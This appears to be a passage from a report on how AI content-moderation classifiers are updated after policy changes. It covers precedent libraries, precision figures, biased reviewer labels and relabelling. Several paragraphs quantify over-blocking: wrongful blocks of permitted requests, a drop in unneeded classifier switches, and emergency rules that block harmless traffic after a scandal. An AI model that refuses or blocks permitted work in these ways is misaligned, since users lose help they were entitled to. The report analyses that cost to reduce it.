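Another option is to keep a library of decided cases and change their labels when the policy changes. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing a model similar past examples let Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using precedents to determine the label. Its system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, summarises a post in a fixed format but keeps suspicious phrases word for word. It then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 and assigns the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

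The test used posts about conflict between men and women, before and after a policy change that altered 20% of the labels. Average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model, but only from 84.6% to 82.9% for the precedent system. The comparison seems to favour the precedent system, because its library received the new labels while the fine-tuned model apparently kept its old training. It still shows how much precision a classifier can lose when its training is out of date. The precedent system avoids retraining, but its library still has to be relabelled. If the change affected the library as much as the whole collection, about 8,000 precedents needed new labels.

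### Published results before and after a change

The best published measurements concern classifiers rather than whole applications. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled items from live traffic to their training data, average precision across all thresholds rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. For violence it rose only from 0.532 to 0.640. Examples from a company's own users can evidently greatly improve a classifier, though more for some harms than for others.

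Figures for changes to a live product usually cover only one kind of error. Anthropic measured an 85% drop in biology-related switches after retraining Fable 5's classifier. This is strong evidence of less disruption, but a full assessment also needs the change in missed violations. Randomly assigning accounts to the old or new rule would also separate the rule's effect from that of a new model, which Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's teen protections could not do. A company could publish both error rates without revealing any conversations.

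### How the loop can mislead a company

A company that learns only from its own decisions can repeat its mistakes, because when it blocks a prompt, it never sees whether the model would have answered safely. In the running example, pre-moderation blocks 5,595 requests a day, of which only 600 break a rule. The company can generate responses to a random sample of these blocked prompts in a test environment, as it does when it measures the overlap between layers. In a sample of 500, about 446 blocks would turn out to be wrongful. The company should leave out requests for child abuse images, which it must not produce even for a test.

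Reviewers mostly see what the checks have flagged. Suppose users send 500 threats a day in English and 500 in Hindi, and the classifier catches 90% of the English ones but only 10% of the Hindi ones. Reviewers then label 450 English threats and 50 Hindi ones. If the company retrains on those labels, the new classifier gets nine times as many English examples as Hindi ones and may well stay weak in Hindi. The company can correct this by also labeling a random share of unflagged exchanges, with extra samples from languages and groups the classifier is known to handle badly.

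Labels made under an old policy can stay in the training data after the policy changes. If the data contains 300 grandchild scripts that reviewers once labelled acceptable, the next classifier will learn to allow them. The company should record the policy version with every label, as Pinterest does. When a rule changes, it can run the new rule over the old data and have people relabel only the items where the result conflicts with the old label, which is much cheaper than relabelling everything. It should also review past decisions about users under the new rule, especially when the change concerns danger to life, as with OpenAI's criteria for police referrals.

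A scandal can push a company towards blocking too much, because a scam victim may be on the evening news while people whose harmless messages were blocked rarely complain. Suppose the company then blocks every message that mentions both a relative and money, including 0.5% of acceptable traffic. It would wrongly block about 4,500 more exchanges a day than under the draft rule, to stop perhaps five more scam scripts. The company can guard against this by setting a limit on wrongful blocks before any crisis and giving emergency rules an expiry date. Supporters of an emergency rule could then renew it only by showing, from a random sample of blocked exchanges, that it still stops enough harm to justify the wrongful blocks.
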